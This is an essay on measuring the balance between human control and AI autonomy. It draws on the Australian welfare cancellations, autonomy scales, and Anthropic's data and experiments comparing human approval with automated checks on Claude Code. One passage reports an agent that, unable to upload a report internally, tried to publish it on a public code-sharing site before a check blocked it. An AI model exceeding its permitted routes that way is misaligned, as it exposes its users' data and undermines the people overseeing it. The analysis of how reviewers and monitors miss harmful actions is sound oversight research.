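# How to measure the right balance of human control and AI autonomy

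## What it means for a balance of control and autonomy to be appropriate

The balance of human control and AI autonomy is the division of decisions between people and AI systems. An AI system may make some decisions alone and others only with a person's approval, and people make the rest. Companies, public agencies and legislatures set this division whenever they put AI to work, and researchers have tried to measure what it should be. Some of their methods come from the study of hazardous technology and are much older than current AI. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), an early guide in that field by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, was written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

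### The Australian welfare cancellations

One question about the balance of control and autonomy is whether a computer may stop a person's welfare payment without a human approving it. In Australia, people looking for work receive income support on conditions such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 a largely automated system has applied the penalties for those who don't. After a long series of warnings and penalties, the payment is cancelled, and the person goes four weeks without it and has to apply again. Until 2022 the law required officials to impose this final penalty if they found no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether stopping the money was the right response to this person's failure. Someone might, for instance, have missed a morning appointment but turned up the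 same afternoon.

The software did not change. When an official found no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment at once, without anyone considering whether it should be cancelled. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people unlawfully had their payments cancelled in this way before the responsible department paused the cancellations in July 2024.

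Anyone who traces the workflow can see how much autonomy the system had. A person took part in every case but decided only whether there was an excuse, while the program decided whether the money stopped. How much autonomy the system should have had is a separate question that tracing the workflow can't settle. Parliament had settled it here with one word, which gave the Ombudsman a standard for judging the system. A company deciding whether its AI agent may issue refunds usually has no such standard.

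### Authority and capability

Decision authority is the right to decide what is done, as distinct from the ability to do it. AI autonomy is the extent to which an AI system decides and acts without a person's approval. Human control is people's power to direct, approve, stop or reverse what the system does. Human review is one form of control, in which a person checks an action before it takes effect. The Australian program had more autonomy than anyone had lawfully given it, and it needed no intelligence for this because its cancelling step followed a fixed rule.

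Conversely, a very capable system can have little authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that human organisations routinely work this way. An employee who could do a job well alone may still need a manager's approval. The paper's framework, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, rates what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do on separate scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a strong agent stop at regular intervals for feedback, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A benchmark score cannot show how much involvement the agent requires from its user.

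One reason to withhold authority from a capable system is that its actions may be hard to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which is up to the designer, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action and on what undoing it would require. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where a programmer can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Even if the two agents were equally skilled, it would be odd to give them equal freedom.

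### Deciding who decides

If being able to make a decision doesn't give an AI the authority to make it, someone has to grant that authority. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent sets of ethical principles for AI and found that four of them stated a principle of autonomy. From these four they drew a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. People may delegate a decision when an overriding reason, such as efficacy, outweighs the loss of control, but they should always be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

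People can control a decision by making it themselves or by keeping the power to take it back from software, and a measurement can easily miss the second kind of control. Suppose software makes nearly all of one agency's routine decisions, but the agency can return any of them to people within a day. In a second agency, software makes only a few decisions, but nobody can now take them back from it. In the sense that matters to Floridi and Cowls, people in the first agency have kept more control.

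The model does not specify which people decide, and Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that a small fraction of humanity is building systems that change life for nearly everyone else. In Australia, nobody decided to delegate the new discretion to the software, which ended up with it by default. The department's policy staff thought its lawyers knew that cancellation was automatic, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Taking the discretion back was also difficult, and after the pause another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a neighbouring section of the act.

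Britain used to prohibit wholly automated decisions that had significant effects, with narrow exceptions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this prohibition with a more permissive regime built on safeguards. When the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, they changed the conditions under which a lender could let an algorithm decide, although the algorithm's accuracy had not changed.

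### Four standards

To call an allocation of decisions appropriate is to say that it meets some standard, and people have at least four in mind.

The easiest standard to calculate is that the allocation should give the best results for its cost. By this standard, a system should decide alone when its mistakes would cost less than the people, time and delay needed to prevent them. The "efficacy" in Floridi and Cowls's model is a reason of this kind. The standard is attractive because the answer is arithmetic once the inputs are known, but the total doesn't show who bears the losses.

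An allocation can also be appropriate because its risk is socially acceptable. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and adds that we must then ask "acceptable to whom?" and "given what else?" Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, earlier made both points about technology in general, arguing that people should judge a risk together with its benefits and consider the views of everyone exposed to it.

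Another standard is value consensus, the degree to which the people concerned agree on which values a decision should serve and how to rank them. Some take a high degree of consensus as a reason to delegate the decision to AI. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, discuss a driverless car that must protect either its passenger or a pedestrian. They argue that society should agree on which to prioritize, and that programmers should not decide this alone. They also note that people from different cultures answer the question differently, which is why the degree of consensus matters.

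Finally, someone should be able to answer for the outcome. Zheng and colleagues argue that an organisation should give an agent no more autonomy than it is prepared to be accountable for. Liu and Xu connect the standard to meaningful human control, under which a system responds to relevant human reasons and a person can fairly answer for what it does. Legal responsibility alone may not meet that standard. Under Australian social security law, a decision by a computer program counts as a decision of the department's Secretary, so the Secretary was answerable for each of the 964 cancellations from the start, despite not having considered any of them.

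The standards give conflicting results in the Australian case. If officials would have cancelled nearly all of those payments anyway, automatic cancellation may well have given the best results for its cost. The law also made someone answerable for it. But advocacy groups had long warned of the risk to the most vulnerable job seekers, and Parliament, whose decisions are the closest thing available to a statement of shared values, had asked for a judgement in each case.

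### Harm, scales and preferences

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls this the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. For example, a job seeker on the lowest Australian rate, 715.10 dollars a fortnight, loses four weeks' money, or 1,430.20 dollars, if the payment is cancelled. Suppose one in fifty automatic cancellations (an invented proportion) is a mistake that an official would have avoided by considering the circumstances. The expected harm of each cancellation is then 0.02 × 1,430.20, or about 28.60 dollars, so a human review costing 40 dollars would cost more than the expected harm it prevented, even if it caught every mistake.

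But the payment already leaves people below the poverty line, and the Ombudsman describes the effect of losing it as potentially catastrophic. If we keep the same facts but count the severity as ten times the missing money, the expected harm becomes 286 dollars. A 40-dollar review is then worth having even if its catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a check stops) is only one in five, because it prevents about 57 dollars of harm.

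The probability is also hard to determine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an engineer can treat the failure rate of a component with a long service record as known, whereas experts' estimates for a new type of component need continual updating. A newly deployed AI system is much more like the new component.

An autonomy level is a position on an ordered scale that runs from "a person decides and acts" to "the AI decides and acts alone". The scale gives only an order, so level 4 is above level 3, but the steps need not be equal, and level 4 is not twice level 2. On the five-level scale of Zheng and colleagues, one step takes an agent from giving advice to taking action, and the next removes human supervision of individual actions. These two steps have no common unit. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels to suit their company's reviews, and they expect that other organisations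 may want a different number. An average over such levels therefore means little. A firm with one agent at level 1 and another at level 5 does not have the same exposure as a firm with two agents at level 3.

Researchers can ask people what they prefer (expressed preferences) or infer it from what they do (revealed preferences). Both can mislead. In May 2025, about 29% of the job seekers in Australia's employment service met their obligations through online tools instead of a provider. A researcher could treat this as a revealed preference for software over caseworkers only after finding out how freely the job seekers chose the online tools and whether they knew how the software could affect their payments.

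### Acceptance and acceptability

Even a perfect measurement of what people prefer would show only whether they tolerate a risk or an arrangement (acceptance), not whether they ought to (acceptability). In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016), Taebi gives six reasons why policymakers who look only at acceptance can overlook what is ethically wrong with a technology.

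People may accept something based on false or incomplete information. A company in Louisiana asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them that it was a uranium enrichment plant, and never gave them a quantified estimate of the risk. It also matters who does the accepting, and the company consulted communities farther away but not those next to the proposed sites. People may also accept for a bad reason, as when compensation works as a bribe, or through an unfair procedure. And some of the risk may fall on people whom nobody can ask or nobody thought to ask, such as future generations or the inhabitants of other countries. If Australian job seekers said in a survey that they were content with automatic penalties, but nobody had told them about the discretion that Parliament had created, their acceptance would be based on incomplete information.

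This problem gets worse with time, because people put up with many unwanted outcomes once a technology is in place. *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability* (Moesker, Pesch and Doorn, 2024) makes this point, drawing on earlier research on energy projects. So tolerance of an AI system two years after its launch is weak evidence that launching it was right. The paper also found that different fields use "acceptance" and "acceptability" differently. In studies of innovation, "acceptability" often means willingness to adopt a product, which is an attitude and therefore counts as acceptance under the definitions used here. A reader of a survey has to check which of the two it measured.

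Taebi is equally critical of ethical analysis that leaves out people's opinions, because those who bear a risk have a moral right to information about it and a claim to consent, and they often know things about their own situation that experts don't. But giving every individual a veto would stop almost any collective project. Taebi proposes going back and forth between people's judgements about particular cases, the principles behind those judgements and wider moral theory, revising each until they fit together. People's acceptance counts as evidence in this process, but other considerations can outweigh it.

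### Measuring a balance and justifying it

Measuring a balance means establishing what authority a system has, what human control achieves, and how far both depart from some standard. Justifying the balance means giving reasons for that standard. The Ombudsman made a similar division. Its first 2025 report compared the cancellations with the statute and found them unlawful, but left the question of whether the decision-making was fair and reasonable to a second report. That report appeared on 9 December 2025, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

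Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, argues that risk involves both facts and values, and rejects the views that it is purely a matter of measurement or a social construction independent of physical facts. Each of the four standards also involves both facts and values.

| Standard | What research can find out | What people must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Best results for the cost | How often the system errs; what review costs and catches | What counts as harm, and how heavily |
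| Socially acceptable risk | What people tolerate, say and do | Whose tolerance counts, and what would override it |
| Shared values | How far people agree, and on what | How much agreement is enough, and what is owed to those who disagree |
| Someone can answer | Who could have stepped in, and what they knew | What it is fair to hold against them |

The columns overlap, because finding out the facts also involves choices. A test that decides who loses a payment can err by cancelling payments that should continue or by continuing payments that should be cancelled, and guarding more strictly against one error usually produces more of the other. When an aircraft engine may have a defect, nearly everyone would rather delay a sound plane than fly a faulty one. People don't agree in this way about welfare, so whoever sets the standard of proof is taking a side on which error is worse.

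A single score can hide all of this. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes rating each action of an AI agent from 0 to 100. A language model scores the action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions of risk, people refine the scores where needed, and the rating is the weighted average multiplied by 100. With the paper's sample cut-offs, the system approves actions below 30 automatically and passes those above 60 to a person. An action that scores 0.2 for privacy and 0.9 for damage to someone's livelihood would be rated 55 if the two had equal weight, and no person would need to see it. If livelihood had three times the weight of privacy, the rating would be 72.5 and the action would go to a person. Lowering the upper cut-off to 50 would send it to a person under either weighting.

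## Describing how much authority an AI system has

AURA rates individual actions, but authority can also be rated by decision, task or occupation. The same system can look closely supervised or unsupervised depending on the unit, so anyone describing its authority has to choose the unit before the scale.

### Choosing the unit

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that handles refund claims. A study of occupations might report that AI does a third of the shop's customer service, but that figure wouldn't show whether the agent can pay out the shop's money. Handling one claim is a task that contains at least two decisions, whether to refund and how much, and each decision leads to actions such as sending the payment.

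Authority is the right to settle a decision, so the decision is usually the best unit to start from. In the Australian example, a person was involved in every case, but nobody considered whether to cancel the payment. Only a study of the separate decisions, rather than of whole cases, would have shown this.

Surveys tend to use larger units, because workers can describe their tasks more easily than their separate decisions. The Human Agency Scale, for instance, measures how much human involvement each task needs. Studies of software logs use smaller units, because logs record actions. Actions are easy to count, but a series of permitted actions can have a combined effect that nobody approved. For example, an agent that may refund up to 50 dollars without approval could refund the same customer 50 dollars ten times.

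### Placing one agent on several scales

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, and set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In the wording that later researchers made standard, they are roughly these:

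1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
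9. The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person.

The two did not present level 10 as the goal. They advised leaving higher-level planning and decisions to people for the time being, since nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous undersea robot.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a shorter scale, which specifies who decides, who acts and who may veto. At level 1 the person decides and acts alone, and at level 2 the system adds suggestions. At level 3 the system decides and acts if the person agrees, at level 4 it does so unless the person vetoes, and at level 5 the person has no role. They tested the scale on a navigation task in which an expert system (a program built from experts' rules) did part of the work. When the program failed, people who had lost track of the situation were slower to decide. The level of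 control they had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role left to the user:

1. An operator plans and runs the work, and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and acts, and may have no means of taking over.
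4. An approver deals with the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

The paper uses one example request to illustrate all five roles: a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The operator chooses what to look up while the agent suggests search terms, whereas the observer just receives a finished report.

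The table shows where the scales differ by placing four versions of the refund agent on them. Each version leaves less to the employee than the one before.

| What happens to a claim | Sheridan and Verplank | Endsley and Kiris | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee works on the claim, the agent suggests an amount, and the employee pays | 4 | 2 | 1 (operator) |
| The agent handles the claim and pays once an employee approves | 5 | 3 | 4 (approver) |
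| The agent pays after an hour unless an employee objects | 6 | 4 | Between 4 and 5 |
| The agent pays and then notifies an employee | 7 | 5 | 5 (observer) |

The second version is one step from the first on the two older scales but three steps on the newest, because the employee no longer works on claims and only approves payments. The third version doesn't fit any level on the newest scale. The employee isn't an approver, since nobody has to approve the refund, but can still block an individual payment, which an observer cannot do. If the shop replaced the notices with a log that employees could consult, the fourth version would rise to level 8 on the oldest scale and stay at the same level on the other two.

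In every version but the first, the agent also gathers the evidence, and none of the three scales records this separately. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gives each its own level of automation. In the second version of the refund agent, the first two stages are almost fully automated, and the employee becomes involved only at the third. If the agent's summary leaves out the customer's photograph of the broken lamp, the employee approves or refuses the refund without seeing it.

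*Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of whether people find automated judging fair, applies the four stages to court decisions. It defines full automation of the first stage as the computer gathering, filtering and ranking the material without displaying any of it, so a judge could in principle still make the final decision without ever seeing the file.

### Capability and permission

Some scales mix authority with skill, so a low rating does not always mean that an agent has little freedom. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky that runs from L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, while an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The study placed its own agents at about L2, although they sent emails, managed files and ran commands on a computer by themselves. The low rating was a reason for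 concern because agents with this much freedom could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

*ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for autonomous robots, treats capability as a property of the system, and permission as dependent on both the system and its setting. A robot permitted to run a warehouse alone would have the same skills in a care home, but its permission would not apply there because the people around it, the rules and the supervision are different. The scheme also requires more evidence for each higher level, including more supervised hours and fewer human interventions.

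Zheng and colleagues turned the separation between capability and autonomy into a procedure. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, which limits its autonomy, so an agent at C4 can receive at most autonomy level A4. They then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. At A1 the agent acts only when a person calls on it, and if even that is too risky, the project needs a redesign. The company used the procedure on a highly capable data-engineering agent and deliberately gave it less autonomy than its capability rating allowed.

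The ratings for skill and permission are not independent, because *ARC* counts a low rate of human intervention, which is evidence of skill, towards a higher permission. But under the procedure, a new model that scores better does not automatically get wider powers. Someone has to grant them.

### Reach and reversibility

Neither rating covers how much an agent can affect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls this its agency and gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. That agent may run all day without supervision, and so have high autonomy, but it can do very little.

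*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* divides this reach into five levels. At the first, the agent only reasons about material that someone supplies. The second level adds safe local tools, the third adds read-only access to outside sources, and the fourth lets the agent write things that are easy to undo, such as drafts. At the fifth, it makes changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The refund agent is therefore at the fifth level whenever it pays a refund, even if an employee approves every one. The shop could reduce the agent's reach without changing the approval rules, for instance by having it create pending refunds that the payment system releases the next morning.

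The paper argues for considering the two together because an agent with more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct its errors, so its reach has to be smaller. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard can run almost unsupervised, because it can't alter any official record. One that files contracts by itself is much harder to justify. The paper draws curves of equally viable combinations to illustrate the judgement that one design can suit a given setting better than another. It assumes no formula behind the curves, so nobody could use them to calculate the right level for the refund agent.

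### One scale or several

A single level hides most of the refund agent's stage-by-stage profile, capability rating, permission and reach. Shneiderman objected in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a one-dimensional scale also assumes that more automation must mean less human control. He put the two on separate axes and argued that designers should often aim for high levels of both. A refund agent could pay every valid claim within seconds while employees set its limits, watched its payments and reversed the bad ones. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) adds that the two axes also distinguish systems that fail through too much automation and too little control from those that fail through the reverse.

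Even a carefully built scale can fail to rank systems by how much authority they have. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) defines ten levels by assigning four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to a person, a computer or both. At level 7 the computer generates the options and the person selects one, while at level 8 both generate options and the computer selects. The person no longer makes the selection at level 8 but helps to generate the options, so it isn't obvious that the computer has more authority than at level 7.

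They also had thirty students play a game in which coloured boxes moved towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. The students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer mainly helped carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where they and the computer devised strategies together. It made no significant difference whether the person or the computer selected the option. The experiment shows that a higher level need not mean better or worse performance, though a student game is weak evidence about modern AI agents.

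Several recent schemes therefore report a profile covering several dimensions. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing a clinical robot by what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves, overrides and answers for it. Engin's *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (2025) uses three continuous dimensions: decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. Engin argues that fixed categories can't keep up with systems that developers keep updating, but acknowledges that validated measures for the three dimensions don't exist yet. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores seven dimensions from 0 to 5, once for periods when a user has given the system a task and once for idle periods. It keeps the two overall scores separate, but each is an average of ordered levels and so means little.

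Defenders of a single scale reply that people need to compare cases. Lawyers, risk managers and engineers review agents together at ExxonMobil, and Zheng and colleagues argue that such a group applies a few intuitive levels more consistently than a complicated scheme. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. A buyer could check one number, and other agents could read it automatically.

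A level number describes an AI system's authority only within one scale. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) compares the scales that different fields use. Surgery has six levels, based on who acts and who decides, while a NASA report on navigation has seven. Another scale puts systems that learn one level above autonomous systems that don't. People in one field therefore learn very little from a "Level 3" rating in another. Even within one scale, a system may not fit any level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* fixes the capability, decision authority, form of oversight and scope together at each level, so a capable product under tight supervision doesn't match any of them.

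The crudest scale records only whether a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the idea of a loop to control systems, where signals travel from the machine to the operator and back. Most decision systems have no such return path. For example, an employee who approves refunds may never learn which of them were fraudulent. "On the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but doesn't have to, so the term can apply even when nobody is watching.

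A single level is enough for a company with hundreds of agents to choose which ones to examine first. To decide what any one agent may do, the company needs the profile, including at least the agent's reach and whether anyone can undo its actions.

### Assigning a level

Developers could assign a level by reading an agent's code or by testing it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues inspect the orchestration code, which connects the model to its tools and users, and score it for impact and oversight. Inspecting code is inexpensive and avoids running an agent that might be dangerous. But code can only show that an approval step exists, not what people do when they reach it.

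*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes setting an agent's level by the least human help it needs to pass a test. The tester sets a pass mark and first lets the agent attempt the tasks alone, with a person on standby. If the agent reaches the mark, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the person starts approving and rejecting its actions, then giving advice, and so on, until it passes.

An agent may need help because its developer made it stop and ask, or because it is bad at the work. The test could place both kinds of agent at level 3, though a better model would raise the level of only the second. An agent's level on the test therefore depends partly on its capability, although the scale's inventors meant to keep the two separate. A tester could reduce this problem by recording why the agent asked for help each time.

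### Autonomy in everyday use

The level of autonomy an agent is designed for doesn't show how much freedom people actually give it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied this freedom using two kinds of data. The first came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions. The second was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that its customers had built.

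Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Duration is a weak proxy for autonomy. A faster model appears less autonomous because it finishes the same work sooner, while harder assignments take longer and make a model appear more autonomous. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, which may help to explain the fall in duration. A later study by Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, so any trend in such data partly reflects the arrival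 of new users.

Approval settings are a closer measure of authority, because they record what the user has agreed to in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The product asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the increase may come from people discovering an option they would have chosen on the first day. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the share among those who remain even if nobody changed their mind.

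Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more input. Users also interrupt for reasons other than control. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help.

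Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. Counting these pauses doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

Anthropic studied the customers' agents by having Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaging the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on whether a system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Anthropic had no fixed criteria for each score, and it considers the scores better for comparing actions than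 for judging a single action.

Claude also estimated that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. The first figure is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may also review the results later, where Anthropic can't see them. Even 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Because the sample counts calls, an agent that edits files hundreds of times affects these percentages far more than one that makes a single large payment.

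### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that models can handle significantly more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It gives three reasons. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas one would expect jumps at each model release if capability alone were responsible. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

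The last comparison is the weakest, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the turn's length is the time the model took. If the agent worked seven times as fast as a person (an invented figure), 42 minutes of its work would equal 4.9 hours of human work, and there would be no gap. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and few shops would let an agent pay refunds unsupervised if it got half of them wrong.

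Short turns don't show that anyone is restricting the agent, either, because a turn ends when the work is done. A person who asks for a one-line correction gets a short turn however much freedom the agent has. The smooth trend is consistent with an overhang, but it would also appear if people adopted each new model gradually. The staff figures are the best evidence of the three because they cover whether tasks succeeded as well as how much freedom the agent had. But they come from people at the company that builds the tool, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

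Usage data record how much authority people grant an AI system, which depends on defaults and habit as much as on their judgement of the model. Anthropic could separate these causes by starting some new users with approval switched on and others with it switched off, then comparing which setting each group kept and how its work turned out. If most people kept the setting they started with, the rise from 20% to 40% would be weak evidence about trust.

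Even if an overhang exists, it would not settle whether agents should be allowed more autonomy. In the terms of Zheng and colleagues, it would show that agents work below the ceiling set by their capability, which is where a careful organisation may want them. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. This is more modest than a call for more autonomy. As evidence that experienced users still monitor agents, Anthropic cites the rising rate of interruptions, but it did not measure how many harmful actions those interruptions stopped.

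## Testing what human control achieves

If an online shop requires an employee to approve every refund, its records will show an approval beside every refund it pays, including the fraudulent ones. "A human in the loop" describes a formal arrangement, and researchers can test whether that arrangement prevents any harm.

### Planting harmful actions

The basic test is to plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer stops. The shop could invent 100 fraudulent claims, have its agent propose to pay them, and scatter the proposals among several weeks of genuine ones. Employees would know that the shop sometimes tests them, but not when. The share of planted payments they refuse is their catch rate. The shop would then run the same 100 proposals through an automated check and record whether the employee, the check, both or neither stopped each one.

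The number of payments that the employees and the check each stop doesn't show how much the employees add. Suppose that, of 100 planted payments, the employees stop 30 and the check stops 70. The employees add nothing if the check's 70 include all of their 30, but if the two sets don't overlap, the employees and the check together stop all 100.

The shop also has to count the genuine claims that each reviewer refuses, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every fraudulent claim. The planted claims should be about as rare and as hard to spot as real fraud, because employees who often see crude forgeries will soon start watching for them.

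### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for individual and team plans so that an automated check, rather than the user, approves each action. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this check with human review.

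A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to write code in a workspace built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

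The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the check stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The check allowed 6 of the commands that the testers stopped.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the catch rate by just over half a percentage point.

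People also helped least with the commands that the check missed. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check stopped, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Presumably some harmful commands are hard for both people and the check to detect.

The total of 943 holds only if a person can add a refusal but can't cancel one. In the product, a blocked agent usually looks for a safer route, but it may also ask the user to approve the command. If users approved commands as readily as the testers did, only the 137 (13%) that both the testers and the check had stopped would stay blocked. Users would probably take more care after a warning, but the experiment didn't test this. The designers meant the check to block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user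 approves them, so a user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

The testers' catch rate also fell as they worked, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is probably because people stop reading prompts after approving dozens of harmless ones. But it may also be partly because testers who clicked quickly from the start were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before the dangerous command appeared.

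### How much weight the test can bear

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read a command before approving it than a developer who could delete a company's customer records. But people tend to be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to spot than most real mistakes. The experiment can't show which of these opposing influences was stronger.

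Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run for longer. A company that tests its own check may unintentionally choose commands the check handles well. An outside group could settle this by repeating the experiment with its own commands. It should also report the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for the experiment. One customer, Gusto, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

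Even so, real users would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the automated check, and data from ordinary use suggest that they don't. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison involves real projects, but it covers only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

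Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on) themselves. The experiment gives little support for this advice, since people added only six catches in 1,053. The advice makes sense if engineers read more carefully when their own servers are at risk, which someone could test by planting commands in that setting. It may also make sense if one extra catch would prevent a loss large enough to justify the effort of review.

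### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes the 3% figure as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex.

However, a rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands reviewers catch. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands, so approving 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Rejecting a plan doesn't show that it was dangerous either, since the user may have just wanted a different design. The evidence of poor review comes from the planted commands. The 39% figure is evidence that users of the same product can disagree with it when asked about something they have opinions on.

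This is a reason to ask people to judge plans instead of every command. But an approved plan doesn't cover what an agent does when the plan fails. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check blocked it. Nobody reading the original plan would have seen that step. After a person has judged the purpose of the work, a check on each action can catch departures from it.

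### Confident reviewers who miss errors

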